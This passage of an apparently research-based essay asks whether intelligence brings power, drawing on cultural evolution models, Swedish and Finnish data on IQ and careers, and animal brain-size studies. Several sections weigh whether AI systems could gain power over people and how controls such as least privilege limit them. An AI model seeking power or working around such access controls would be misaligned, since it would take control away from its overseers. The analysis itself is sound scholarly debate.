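exp(−e^(−(x − a − β ln N)/β))

This is the original curve moved up by β ln N. The best of N people is therefore expected to be β ln N above the average. Adding the two parts gives

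Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Average skill holds steady when this is zero, so a population keeps the skill only if it has more than

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

learners. For α/β = 7 the threshold is about 616 people, and for α/β = 9 it is about 4,550. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 effective learners for a given skill, starting from a population of about 4,000 and leaving out children and the sex that didn't practise it. The lower figure also leaves out the old. The table compares 800 learners with an imaginary pool of 5,000 before the sea rose.

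| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed | Change per generation with 5,000 | Change per generation with 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | gain of 2.1β | gain of 0.3β |
| 9 | 4,550 | gain of 0.1β | loss of 1.7β |

So isolation could degrade the harder skill while the easier one kept improving. Henrich thinks this fits Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer as bone tools vanished. But the hardest skill a group can sustain depends on the logarithm of the group's size, so it falls slowly as the group shrinks. Cutting the pool from 5,000 to 800 lowers it only from about 9.1 to 7.3 on the α/β scale, so the islanders would lose only skills that were already near the limit.

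Henrich also compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, to test whether Tasmania's cool, wet climate made the missing tools unnecessary. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder climate and ate similar animals, yet they had bows, fishing nets, barbed spears and sewn bark canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

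### Objections to the model

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticise both the model and the evidence. They object that learners in small societies often copy their parents rather than the best practitioner. In simulations where people copy only their parents, or whatever most people do, population size does not affect skill. People can also respond to a loss of skill by practising more or accepting a smaller catch from their nets, rather than switching to something simpler.

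Their most damaging point is about Tasmania. The bone point is the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up. People made it by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and passed on a large store of songs, dances and stories, all harder to learn than making a bone point. If so, the islanders lost an easy skill and kept hard ones, the reverse of what the model implies. Even the loss of fishing, which Henrich counts among the most striking changes, is in doubt, because the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals.

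In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that the original paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the formula becomes

Δz̄ = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Change is slower, but the threshold N* stays the same for any p above zero. This reply is weaker than it looks because the formula assumes that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average. At p = 0, when all children copy their parents, it gives no change. If copying a parent were as error-prone as copying an expert, learning from parents would raise the threshold. With half of all copying from parents, and the spread of skill held fixed, the easier skill in the table would need about 380,000 people instead of 616.

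Henrich and colleagues make a stronger case when they cite field studies in which people seek out the best teachers. Young Aka foragers in Central Africa, for example, learn first from their parents and then from great hunters. The researchers also say their argument depends little on Tasmania, which is only one case among many, and they cite laboratory experiments on group size.

The wider evidence is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside a rival cause, such as the riskiness of the environment. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools, and neither accounted for larger societies having more specialists. Henrich and colleagues answer that most of the negative studies used census figures, whereas the theory concerns the number of people who share information, which can be large even for a small band if it is in regular contact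 with its neighbours. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because there are no records of who learned from whom.

Later research has focused on contact between groups. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* simulates Central African foragers over 120,000 years. The correlation between population size and cultural complexity was 0.27 when groups seldom adopted practices from distant groups and 0.47 when they often did. Groups that exchanged enough could keep useful practices even when their numbers were low. According to *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, the effective population can be much smaller than the head count when many people copy one person. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* cites work suggesting that population size predicts tool repertoires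 better among food producers than among hunter-gatherers. The evidence that people depend on inherited knowledge is much stronger than the evidence that population size determines how much of it they keep.

### The cognitive niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual minds a larger role. Like Yudkowsky's story, *The cognitive niche* starts from the evolutionary contest between animals and what they eat. He argues that humans escaped this contest by reasoning about cause and effect. They could invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within one lifetime, while the plants and animals they ate needed many generations to evolve a defence. Prehistoric people are thought to have wiped out many large animals soon after entering new regions.

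In Pinker's explanation, reasoning works alongside language and cooperation between people who aren't related, and each ability makes the others more valuable. Know-how is ideal to trade because people can teach fishing without losing the skill, whereas they no longer have a fish once they give it away. Pinker's account includes shared knowledge, but he sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role beyond "what we call 'history'".

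He illustrates this with an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognised an active burrow by its insects, smoked it with material from old termite nests, and sealed the exits. After they dug several holes and missed the animal, one man knotted a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo. The smoking method was probably traditional, while using the vine seems to have been one man's clever improvisation.

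Boyd and colleagues think this kind of account makes the benefits of culture seem too easy to get. Copying spreads because it takes less effort than discovering things for oneself, but contrary to the usual view, that saving alone doesn't make the population better off. Suppose that useful knowledge brings in 10 units of food and that discovering it uses up 4, so a discoverer ends up with 6. The first few copiers get all 10, so copying spreads. As it spreads, people increasingly copy other copiers, and when the environment changes, more of what they learn is out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers are right only 60 per cent of the time, because they then average 6 units too. That is what everyone would have if nobody had ever copied anyone.

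Copying escapes this trap only if it helps the population produce better knowledge, and Boyd and colleagues suggest three ways it can. People can work things out for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard. They can copy a good bow and improve it slightly. Or they can combine the plaiting from one bow with the shape of another, without knowing why either works.

These mechanisms still need capable learners, who have to judge when a problem is easy, which bow shoots farther and whom to copy. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* defends the cultural account but gives individual intelligence a key role. In that version, many people of fairly weak intelligence, inventing and selecting over generations, can produce what no single genius could. Memory also matters. In the simulations in *Social learning and memory* (Ammar, Fogarty and Kandler, 2023),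 remembering and forgetting allowed social learning to evolve in conditions where earlier models had found it a disadvantage.

In Henrich's formula, better learning can substitute for a larger population. Learners who copy more accurately have a smaller α, and each time α falls by an amount equal to β, the number of people needed to accumulate knowledge falls by a factor of about 2.7. If better brains halved α/β from 14 to 7, the threshold would drop from about 675,000 people to 616. Henrich assumes that all human groups have equal ability, so he doesn't use the model this way. But if the model is roughly right, a modest improvement in learning could have been enough to let a species accumulate knowledge.

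### Whether the human gain could come again

If brains and culture worked together, it is unclear whether a further increase in intelligence would bring another leap like the one from ape to human. Yudkowsky follows this dispute through several rounds in the report that sets out his argument about the brain's energy budget. Humans reached the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, but there are far more humans, and they can talk. We can't credit better brains with the share of the difference that we attribute to numbers and language.

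An obvious objection is that intelligence and shared knowledge can't be separated as causes of human dominance. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra. But no single human discovered and harnessed electricity either. Speech and writing let people build on each other's thinking across centuries, and a species can start doing this only once. If most of the human gain came from that start, a more intelligent being would gain nothing new by repeating it.

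Humans may have only just crossed this threshold, though, with most of the possible gains from sharing knowledge still ahead. People pass on knowledge slowly and lose much of it on the way. Minds that could copy whole skills into each other, or duplicate their best thinker thousands of times, would accumulate far more.

Even so, the first 1 per cent might have brought most of the benefit. In one version of Yudkowsky's example, a civilisation's power is the amount of thinking it accumulates. A thousand people who pass on 1 per cent of their thinking accumulate 10 units, more than a hundred million who pass on nothing. But a thousand who pass on everything accumulate only 1,000 units, while a hundred million who pass on 1 per cent accumulate a million. Yudkowsky replies that the real world is noisier, and that the printing press seems to have led to larger gains than speech or writing had,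 although it came long after people began to accumulate knowledge.

A parallel argument concerns the range of things a mind can grasp. Chimpanzees can't represent the number thirty-seven, but the novelist Greg Egan imagined a theorem that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. Yudkowsky finds this much weaker than the argument about communication, because some people probably can't understand linear algebra. With endless time and paper, such a person could carry out by hand every step of a simulation of John von Neumann's brain and still not understand linear algebra. He concedes that every future technology we can imagine seems graspable by human minds, but that is weak evidence about the technologies we can't imagine.

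Yudkowsky accepts that human ancestors crossed real thresholds. He doubts that such a young species is already far past them, and thinks it even less likely that no more lie ahead. His presumption is sensible, but he admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute one-time gains. The history of one species can't show how many thresholds remain.

Grace points to how much labour large projects take. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. She argues that someone twice as clever as anyone else would earn a larger share of what everyone's labour produces, but wouldn't have technology twice as good. She allows an exception for work that depends on a few outstanding people. If a mathematical problem is just beyond the best mathematician, a slightly better mind would surpass all of humanity at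 it. She also guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing existing knowledge and at coordinating, so a large number of them might do very well even if shared knowledge is what made humans dominant.

The printing press is the most useful evidence in this exchange because it changed how people shared knowledge without changing their brains. If it did cause much of what followed, the gains from sharing knowledge did not end in prehistory. Newcomers who shared knowledge much better than humans do might then repeat the human gain, even if each was no cleverer than a person. But they might find their lead harder to keep than early humans did, because people, unlike chimpanzees, could study, buy or steal much of what the newcomers discovered.

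## The case that power comes from resources and position

The third explanation is that some people today have much more power than others mostly because of their money, allies, office and the trust others place in them. On this view, intelligence is one input among many. Shared knowledge, which helps explain why people today can do so much more than people in the Stone Age, doesn't account for this difference in power, since a president and a bus driver can read the same books.

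Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you, and much less from brilliant scheming. His example is Donald Trump, who has power because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate and that government gives its president a great deal of authority. Anyone else who had won the same election would have commanded the same army. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us about power because their rules isolate and reward strategic reasoning. Go players take turns from an empty board, but candidates for office may start with very different wealth and connections.

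Katja Grace makes a similar case in her list of counterarguments for AI Impacts. Besides intelligence, she lists money, social standing, allies, visible trustworthiness and freedom from discrimination as things that help people gain power, and she knows of no reason why a lead in intelligence should eventually outweigh all the others. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Someone with an IQ of 130 earns, very roughly, $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. An AI system that couldn't own property, vote or collect wages might likewise gain little power, however intelligent it was. But Grace acknowledges that such a system might be very persuasive, and that people might willingly give it power. A clever party can also try to acquire social standing, so standing isn't a wholly separate cause of power from intelligence.

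Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish a system's capability from its power, and trace human power to the use of tools rather than to raw intelligence. They discuss controls on AI such as auditing, fail-safes and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, says they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations. If power comes from tools, whoever controls access to the tools can withhold it, just as a company can employ a very intelligent bookkeeper without letting them sign cheques. But this protection lasts only as long as the people in charge keep withholding access, and a very useful assistant gives them reasons to grant it.

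### Wanting power and being able to get it

On social media, Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, rejected the idea that machines smarter than humans would rule them. He argued that the smartest people don't dominate even among humans. Politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, but the leaders still make the decisions, and most of the staff don't want to replace them. He added that orangutans are clever but not social, and lack the drive to dominate that baboons and wolves have.

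This objection claims both that intelligence doesn't make anyone want to dominate and that it doesn't give anyone the means to. The orangutans are relevant only to the first claim. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* also concentrates on the first, arguing that intelligence no more creates a drive for domination than horns do, and that dominance-seeking correlates more closely with testosterone than with intelligence. But it also says that intelligence was key to social dominance during our evolution as primates, which largely concedes that intelligence provides the means to dominate.

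Whether intelligence brings power depends on whether a person has the means to get it. We can't tell whether an adviser could have got the top job if she never wanted it. The best evidence therefore comes from people who tried for the same positions, which excludes LeCun's contented staff members.

### Test scores and careers

Hundreds of researchers have compared people's test scores with how well they do in life. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) collects the results of meta-analyses, which pool many studies. Each result is a correlation, a number that is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly.

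| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence | Studies pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Education completed | 0.56 | 59 |
| Level of occupation | 0.43 | 45 |
| Productivity of the group a person leads | 0.33 | 14 |
| Promotions at work | 0.28 | 9 |
| Becoming the leader of a group | 0.25 | 65 |
| Income | 0.20 | 31 |
| Popularity in a group | 0.10 | 38 |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 | 5 |

A person with an IQ of 130 scores higher than about 98 per cent of people. That score is two standard deviations above average (a standard deviation, the usual unit of spread, is 15 IQ points). With a correlation of 0.20 between IQ and income, we would expect that person's income to be 0.4 standard deviations above average, which is higher than about 66 per cent of people's if incomes follow a bell curve. The same calculation for occupation gives about 81 per cent. Intelligence clearly helps, but a very large lead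 in it typically brings only a modest lead in income.

Income and education are mostly power to do things, while leading a group and winning a negotiation are closer to power over others. Intelligence has a correlation of 0.25 with leading a group and 0.07 with winning a negotiation. The negotiation figure comes from only 862 people, so it could easily be wrong, but it gives no support to the idea that clever people outnegotiate everyone else.

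Strenze reports that people's adult income has the same correlation, 0.20, with their parents' income as with their own intelligence. Parents' income and intelligence each still predict success after researchers adjust for the other, so a high intelligence score isn't just a sign of wealthy parents. Part of the link between intelligence and success may exist because colleges and employers select people using tests that resemble IQ tests. To that extent, intelligence brings success because people who already control the good positions have chosen to reward it.

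### Chief executives

The people at the top of large organisations are a better test, because they have authority over others. Sweden has unusually good records on them. Its army tested nearly every young man at about 18, so a successful career can't have raised the scores.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2017), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, matched the army's records for 1.3 million men with later company records. About 26,000 of the men were chief executives at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets above about $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83 per cent of men on the cognitive test and was taller than 74 per cent. He had done better than 92 per cent in an interview in which psychologists rated qualities such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. When Adams and colleagues weighted the three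 traits by how well they predicted becoming a chief executive, the interview counted for 58 per cent, the cognitive test 31 per cent and height 12 per cent.

These figures can make intelligence look important or unimportant. Half of the large-company chief executives came from the top 17 per cent of men on the cognitive test, so men in that group were about five times as likely as other men to get such a job. Half also came from the top 5 per cent on the three traits combined, and those men were about nineteen times as likely as the rest to get one. But that top 5 per cent included more than 60,000 men, and only about one in 800 of them ran a large company.

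Many of the others presumably didn't want to run a large company. Adams and colleagues checked this by counting only men who had gone into management. Among those whose combined traits were at least as good as the median large-company chief executive's, there were still more than a hundred lower-level managers for every man who ran a large company. It is hard to believe that nearly all of these managers had turned down the top job. Other factors decided who got it, and Adams and colleagues suggest experience, connections and luck, though they don't measure any of these.

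Once a man becomes chief executive, his pay depends far more on the size of his company than on his traits. Size accounts for 39 per cent of the variation in pay, and the three traits for 9 per cent. Chief executives of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the average man, and still 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues adjusted for the traits.

Family firms show how position can substitute for ability. Chief executives who belonged to the owning family scored about half a standard deviation lower on the army's cognitive test than those in companies without a controlling family. Inheritance explains this for heirs, but founders scored hardly better, and they had not inherited their companies. They may have had drive, contacts or a good idea at the right time, which the test did not measure.

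### Politicians

Political office is the clearest case of power over others, and intelligence is somewhat more closely linked to it than LeCun's argument suggests. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) studied more than 200,000 people who ran for Swedish municipal councils or the national parliament between 1982 and 2010, using the same army tests for the men. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament 0.84, or about 10 and 13 IQ points.

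Family privilege, and the good education that comes with it, can't explain most of the difference between these politicians and the population. Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their own brothers and found a gap 70 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and the population. Brothers tend to have similar scores, so politicians' brothers should be somewhat above average even if voters and parties cared only about individual ability. The fathers of local councillors also had incomes close to those of the population as a whole.

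The candidate records also help separate wanting office from being able to win it. Losing candidates had also run, yet they tended to score lower than winners, who tended to score lower than mayors. The comparison isn't perfect, because some people near the bottom of a party's list may never have wanted a seat.

Able politicians in Sweden got further because other people chose them. Parties there rank their candidates, and very few candidates win a seat by getting enough personal votes to overtake someone higher on the list. Dal Bó and colleagues find that the parties tend to promote more able people. Party members seem to trust able colleagues with office, so intelligence and trust aren't really competing explanations here. A royal court or military junta might select for loyalty or birth instead, and we can't infer from one long-established democracy how often rulers elsewhere have been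 clever.

Even in Sweden, the ranking by cognitive score doesn't match the ranking by power. Doctors, lawyers, academic social scientists and members of parliament all scored higher than mayors on the cognitive test, although Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament. Academic economists and political scientists had some of the highest cognitive scores of the groups compared and some of the lowest leadership scores.

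### The very top of the income scale

If money and position matter more towards the top, the very rich should be no more intelligent than the rich. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) reports this pattern among 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) reports that ability was also unrelated to differences in prestige among jobs such as doctor, judge and member of parliament.

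The economist Marko Terviö looked for the same plateau in Finland and didn't find it. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023) used army tests and earnings records for 336,000 men, with earnings measured between the ages of 35 and 45, as in the Swedish study. Finland and Sweden looked very similar across the lower nine-tenths of earners, but above that the Finnish curve became steeper. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings were, on average, at about the 68th percentile on the cognitive test, and men in the top 1 per cent were at the 80th. Terviö called the reason for the difference a mystery. *Steeper at the Top*, by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, added Norway, with more than 350,000 men from each country. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), Finland and Norway had very similar patterns, and almost no top earners had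 the lowest cognitive scores.

The plateau appears in one country but not in two others, so it looks more like a Swedish peculiarity than a general rule. It may not even hold throughout Sweden, since Adams and colleagues found that cognitive ability kept rising with company size and pay among chief executives. If many top earners work in industries that pay everyone well, ability could predict pay within each industry and still level off overall. Finance may be one such industry. Swedish finance professionals earned more on average than doctors, lawyers or engineers, though their scores were not especially high. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018) found that pay in finance rose sharply over several decades with no sign that its workers had become more talented.

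The disagreement is also limited to the shape of the curve, since the level at the top is much the same in all three countries. The best-paid 1 per cent of men score about one standard deviation above average, a level that about one man in six reaches.

### Small differences and many causes

A score that isn't rare might seem to prove that intelligence matters little. But this is what we should expect whenever success depends on many things at once. Suppose that a person's power depends equally on nine unrelated advantages, such as intelligence, energy, charm, inherited money and luck. Measure each in standard deviations from the average and call them x₁ to x₉. Total advantage is then

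P = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₉) / 3

where dividing by 3, the square root of nine, gives P a standard deviation of 1 as well. People with P = 3 are about one in 740. On average, they are only 3/3 = 1 standard deviation above the mean in each of the nine. Their intelligence would look unremarkable even though it mattered as much as anything else did.

The example also shows why a weak effect among people might become overwhelming between very unequal parties. Someone 10 standard deviations above average in intelligence, and average in everything else, would have P = 10/3, or about 3.3, which is higher than all but about one person in 2,300. Nobody has ever scored that far above average, so no study of people could observe this case.

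The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that extra intelligence keeps helping at the same rate far beyond the human range. The Finnish data mildly support this, because average earnings rose with test scores across the whole range, and slightly faster near the top. But the data cover only human scores. The second assumption is that strength in one thing can make up for weakness in another. If the advantages multiply instead, a party with no standing gets nothing, however intelligent it is. A prisoner in solitary confinement is close to this situation, and so is Grace's imagined AI system without money or rights. But a stranger who arrives in town without friends can make some by being useful or persuasive, and in that case adding the advantages is closer to the truth.

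Defenders of intelligence often say that people are too alike for comparisons between them to show what it can do. Grace replies that human differences aren't small. Her example is chess, where the standard Elo rating system predicts results from the gap between two players' ratings. A player who trails by d points can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, with one point for a win and half for a draw. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart, so the worst could expect about one point from 100,000 games. By rough guesses that Grace takes from an online forum, the gap between random moves and amateur play is somewhere between 400 and 2,800 points. The human range may therefore be as wide as the whole distance from knowing nothing to playing like an amateur. Computers took about four decades to cross it, from amateur level in the 1950s to beating the world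 champion in 1997.

Grace is right that people can differ enormously in what they can do. But chess ratings reflect years of practice as well as intelligence, and a wide range in one trained skill doesn't show a wide range in general ability. IQ scores can't show how wide that range is either, because they only rank people against each other. The chess example even helps the other side in one respect, because it shows that the better thinker wins nearly every time when thinking is almost the only thing that counts. The dispute is then about how much real struggles for power resemble chess, and the Swedish evidence suggests that competition for high office and top jobs isn't very similar.

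### Who gets the benefit

Grace notes that people often get rich and famous by displaying their intelligence, as writers, actors and comedians do, and less often by using it to make decisions about the world, as scientists and engineers do. If intelligence were so useful for strategic action, she argues, using it that way should be rewarded at least as well as displaying it. She allows that the difference may arise only because some fields happen to give most of their rewards to a few stars.

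The career of Richard Trevithick, the steam-engine pioneer who died poor, suggests another explanation. Other people could use his engine whether or not he profited from it, so his intelligence greatly increased Britain's capabilities but barely increased his own. A study comparing his intelligence test score with his wealth would have missed nearly all of the effect of his intelligence.

One career is weak evidence, but there are signs of the same pattern in Finland. Terviö cites research in which about 7 per cent of the men with the highest scores on a test of visual reasoning had become inventors, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those below the median. This advantage, at least sevenfold, is much bigger than the one high scorers usually have in income. If their inventions mostly helped other people, studies of individuals understate how much intelligence adds to the power of a whole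 society.

Studies of individuals can also mislead in the opposite direction, as in the example of villagers haggling over a fixed harvest. If every Swede's test score rose by ten points, Sweden's parliament would still have only 349 seats. The correlations of intelligence with holding office, and its weak correlation with income, therefore can't simply be applied to groups. More intelligent people do somewhat better within a society that already has laws, companies and elections, but a rival society may not recognise those laws or the titles people hold. Testing whether more intelligent groups overpower others requires comparing groups.

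## Whether larger-brained animals survive and spread better

Humans are a single case, but studying other animals allows thousands of comparisons. If intelligence generally brings success, cleverer species should settle in more places and die out less often. Biologists have tested both predictions, mostly over the past twenty years. They usually compare brain size with survival and seldom study whether one species prevailed over another.

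### Relative brain size

Large animals tend to have large brains whether or not they are clever. To work out what brain size to expect for a given body, biologists plot the logarithm of brain mass against the logarithm of body mass for many species and fit a straight line. A species' relative brain size is its distance above or below that line. Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, estimated a slope of 0.667 for mammals, which means that

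expected brain mass = c · (body mass)^0.667

where c is a constant. An animal eight times as heavy as another should therefore have a brain about four times as heavy. If a 1-kilogram species on the line has a 10-gram brain, an 8-kilogram species should have one of 40 grams. If it actually has 50 grams, its brain is 25 per cent larger than expected.

The line relating brain size to body weight differs between groups of mammals. A species can have a large brain for a marsupial but a small one for a mammal of its weight. Sol and colleagues therefore fitted a separate line for each order, a broad grouping such as the carnivores or the primates. Using separate lines instead of a single one can change a result severalfold.

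Biologists can measure relative brain size reliably. Where Sol and colleagues had figures from several sources, about 93 per cent of the variation lay between species and only 7 per cent within them. It is much less certain that relative brain size measures intelligence, because brains also handle smell, sight and movement, and a species might have a large one because it has keen senses. Birds and primates with relatively large brains do invent new behaviour and use tools more often. But *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* cites a comparison of mammals and birds in which performance on tests of self-control rose with absolute brain size and had no strong link with relative size.

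Absolute brain mass best matches results on at least one test of thinking, but among the mammals that Sol and colleagues studied, only relative brain size was related to success in a new region. This may be because a heavy brain usually comes with a heavy body, whose disadvantages cancel the benefit. A relatively large brain may also accompany some other advantage that has little to do with thinking.

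### The cognitive buffer hypothesis

Most of these studies test the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which holds that large brains protect animals against change by letting them alter their behaviour. In Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*, the biologist Eric Abelson gives the example of an animal whose home turns colder. It may be unable to grow thicker fur, but it might build a warmer nest or spend more of the day in the sun. If such adjustments work, large-brained animals should have lower death rates and live longer. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* compared brain size with adult death rates in 220 bird species and found that larger-brained species had lower death rates.

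A large brain also takes energy and time to grow. According to *Long life evolves in large brained bird lineages*, species with relatively large brains develop more slowly and have fewer young at a time. In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) knew of only one experiment on this trade-off, in which guppies bred for large brains had 19 per cent fewer offspring than guppies bred for small brains.

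A large brain helps a species persist only if it prevents enough deaths to make up for the fewer births that come with it. Large brains may lengthen lives, but long lives may also favour the evolution of larger brains, because an animal that lives for decades has more time to use what it learns.

### Animals released in new places

For centuries, people have released birds and mammals in new parts of the world, and each release is a rough experiment on how a species copes with unfamiliar food, predators and weather. In *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments*, Sol, Duncan and colleagues (2005) analysed 645 introductions of 195 bird species and found that species with larger brains relative to their body size were more likely to establish a lasting population.

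They also tested why, using path analysis, which divides a correlation among the routes that could produce it. A route's contribution is the product of the strengths of its links. If a brain one standard deviation larger goes with 0.5 standard deviations more innovation, and each standard deviation of innovation raises a measure of success by 0.4, that route contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Innovation here meant reports of wild birds trying new foods or new ways of feeding. Large brains did seem to help through innovation, and not merely because large-brained birds differ in other ways. Later, *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found that more innovative species established themselves more often in a sample of 247.

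Feeding innovations provide some of the best evidence that intelligence helps animals, because inventing a new way to feed is a much more direct sign of problem-solving than a large brain is. But birdwatchers notice more about familiar species than obscure ones, so counts of innovations are only as reliable as the correction for how closely people have watched each species.

In the 2008 study, Sol and colleagues extended the test to mammals, using brain measurements for 66 introduced species. They counted a release as successful if it led to a persistent population, and they left out releases less than twenty years old because the outcome might still change. Of the 446 releases, 343 succeeded, and relatively large-brained species did better. This remained true after they accounted for the number of animals released, the region and the range of habitats each species could use. It also held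 when they removed the genus *Cervus*, the red deer and its relatives, which people had introduced more often than any other.

The number of animals released was a stronger and more certain predictor of success than brain size, which gives some support to the view that starting resources matter more than intelligence, although both clearly helped. More than three-quarters of the releases succeeded, so most of these mammals managed in a new place whatever their brain size. People also took them there, so the study can't show that large-brained species spread better by themselves.

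Results from other animals are less consistent. *Smart Moves* looked at introduced amphibians and reptiles and found that larger brains relative to body size were associated with success in six of seven regions. In three of the six, the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect, and two of those three had almost no failed introductions on record. In Australasia, the seventh region, larger-brained species did worse. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot Success* (title shortened) looked at parrots in the United States and found no sign that brain size affected which species began to breed there. Only how long ago each species had arrived mattered. Parrots all have fairly large brains, so the differences among them may have been too small to have an effect.

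### Which large mammals survived the last ice age

*Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. Brains don't fossilise, so the researchers measured the space inside the skull. The surviving species had larger brains for their body size, but the size of the difference depended heavily on how the researchers accounted for the species' shared ancestry.

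They fitted parallel lines for living and extinct species and measured the gap between them. Brain size is on a logarithmic scale, so a gap of g means that living species' brains were 10^g times as large as those of extinct species.

| How the comparison handles ancestry | Gap g (rounded) | Survivors' brains larger by |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.26 | 83% |
| Allows each order its own typical brain size | 0.19 | 53% |
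| Uses the whole family tree | 0.06 | 14% |

A simplified example shows how ancestry can produce such differences. Two orders have ten species each. Every species in one has a brain half the expected size, and every species in the other has a brain one and a half times the expected size. Eight of the small-brained species and two of the large-brained species die out. If the expected size is 100, the survivors average 130 and the extinct species average 70, so the survivors' brains are 86 per cent larger. Yet within each order, the survivors and the extinct species had the same relative brain size. Something else about the small-brained order, such as where it lived, could have caused all its losses.

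Ground sloths, the armoured relatives of armadillos, and the giant relatives of kangaroos and wombats all belonged to orders with small brains, and almost none of their large members survived. In Dembitzer and colleagues' data, the biggest extinct species in the sloth order weighed about 4.6 tonnes, while the biggest living one, the giant anteater, weighs about 24 kilograms. These animals also lived in South America and Australia, the continents that lost the most species. Allowing each order its own typical brain size in the analysis removes much of the difference in brain size between extinct and surviving species. Using the whole family tree also accounts for similarities between close relatives within an order, such as two families of sloths.

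The 14 per cent figure is the safest estimate of how much survivors differed from the relatives they most resembled, though none of the three figures is definitive. Allowing for ancestry hides part of the effect if small brains were the reason that whole orders disappeared. But a few related groups that died out together can't be counted as dozens of independent tests. The 14 per cent difference is real, though much smaller than 83 per cent.

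Body size mattered more than brain size. In a model predicting which species died out, body mass and ancestry explained 81 per cent of the variation, and adding brain size raised this to 84 per cent. Dembitzer and colleagues found no sign that brains had evolved faster in the survivors, so these species probably evolved their large brains in response to earlier pressures.

Birds from roughly the same period show no such pattern. *Shared traits underlie prehistoric bird extinctions on continents and islands* (Lemoine, Sayol and Faurby, 2026) compared 426 extinct species with more than 10,000 that survived. Larger birds were much more likely to have died out. On islands, the estimated chance of extinction was 13 per cent for a 100-gram bird and 89 per cent for a 10-kilogram bird. The estimated effect of relative brain size was about a hundredth of the effect of body mass and indistinguishable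 from zero.

Lemoine and colleagues' result is weak evidence against the cognitive buffer hypothesis, because only about 4 per cent of the extinct birds in their study had measured brains. They assigned each of the others the value of its closest relatives, which erases the differences between related species that their method is meant to detect.

### Large brains and endangered mammals

Among mammals alive today, large brains seem to be a disadvantage. *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals* (Abelson, 2016) compared the relative brain sizes of several hundred species with their status on the International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List, which ranks species by extinction risk. Species with relatively large brains were more likely to be at risk, especially those with small bodies. Abelson did not establish the cause of this correlation.

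Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues studied how brain size might affect extinction risk in 474 mammal species. They scored each species' risk from 0 for "least concern" to 4 for "critically endangered" and compared 36 path models linking risk to brain size, body size, breeding and population density. In the models that fitted best, relatively large brains were associated with longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters, and long pregnancies and late weaning were associated with higher risk. In these models, a large brain therefore raised a species' risk through slow reproduction, because a population that breeds slowly takes longer to replace its losses.

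The analysis of the whole sample found no direct effect of brain size, good or bad, once it had accounted for breeding and population density, but it could not rule one out. In a check that treated the Red List categories as ranks, the estimate for brain mass was 0.41, with a plausible range from −1.07 to 2.11. The estimates for pregnancy and weaning were both about 0.5. A direct benefit or harm from brain size could therefore be larger than the effects the analysis did find.

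In primates, larger brains were directly linked to a higher risk of extinction, beyond what slow breeding and sparse populations could explain. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues don't identify the reason, but hunters and traders may single these animals out, or the forests they depend on may be disappearing faster.

The results also differed by type of threat. Among 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, slower-breeding species were again at greater risk of extinction. Among 40 species affected by habitat loss but not exploitation, no trait predicted risk, but only 11 of them were classed as threatened, which is too few to tell whether brain size matters when habitat loss is the main threat.

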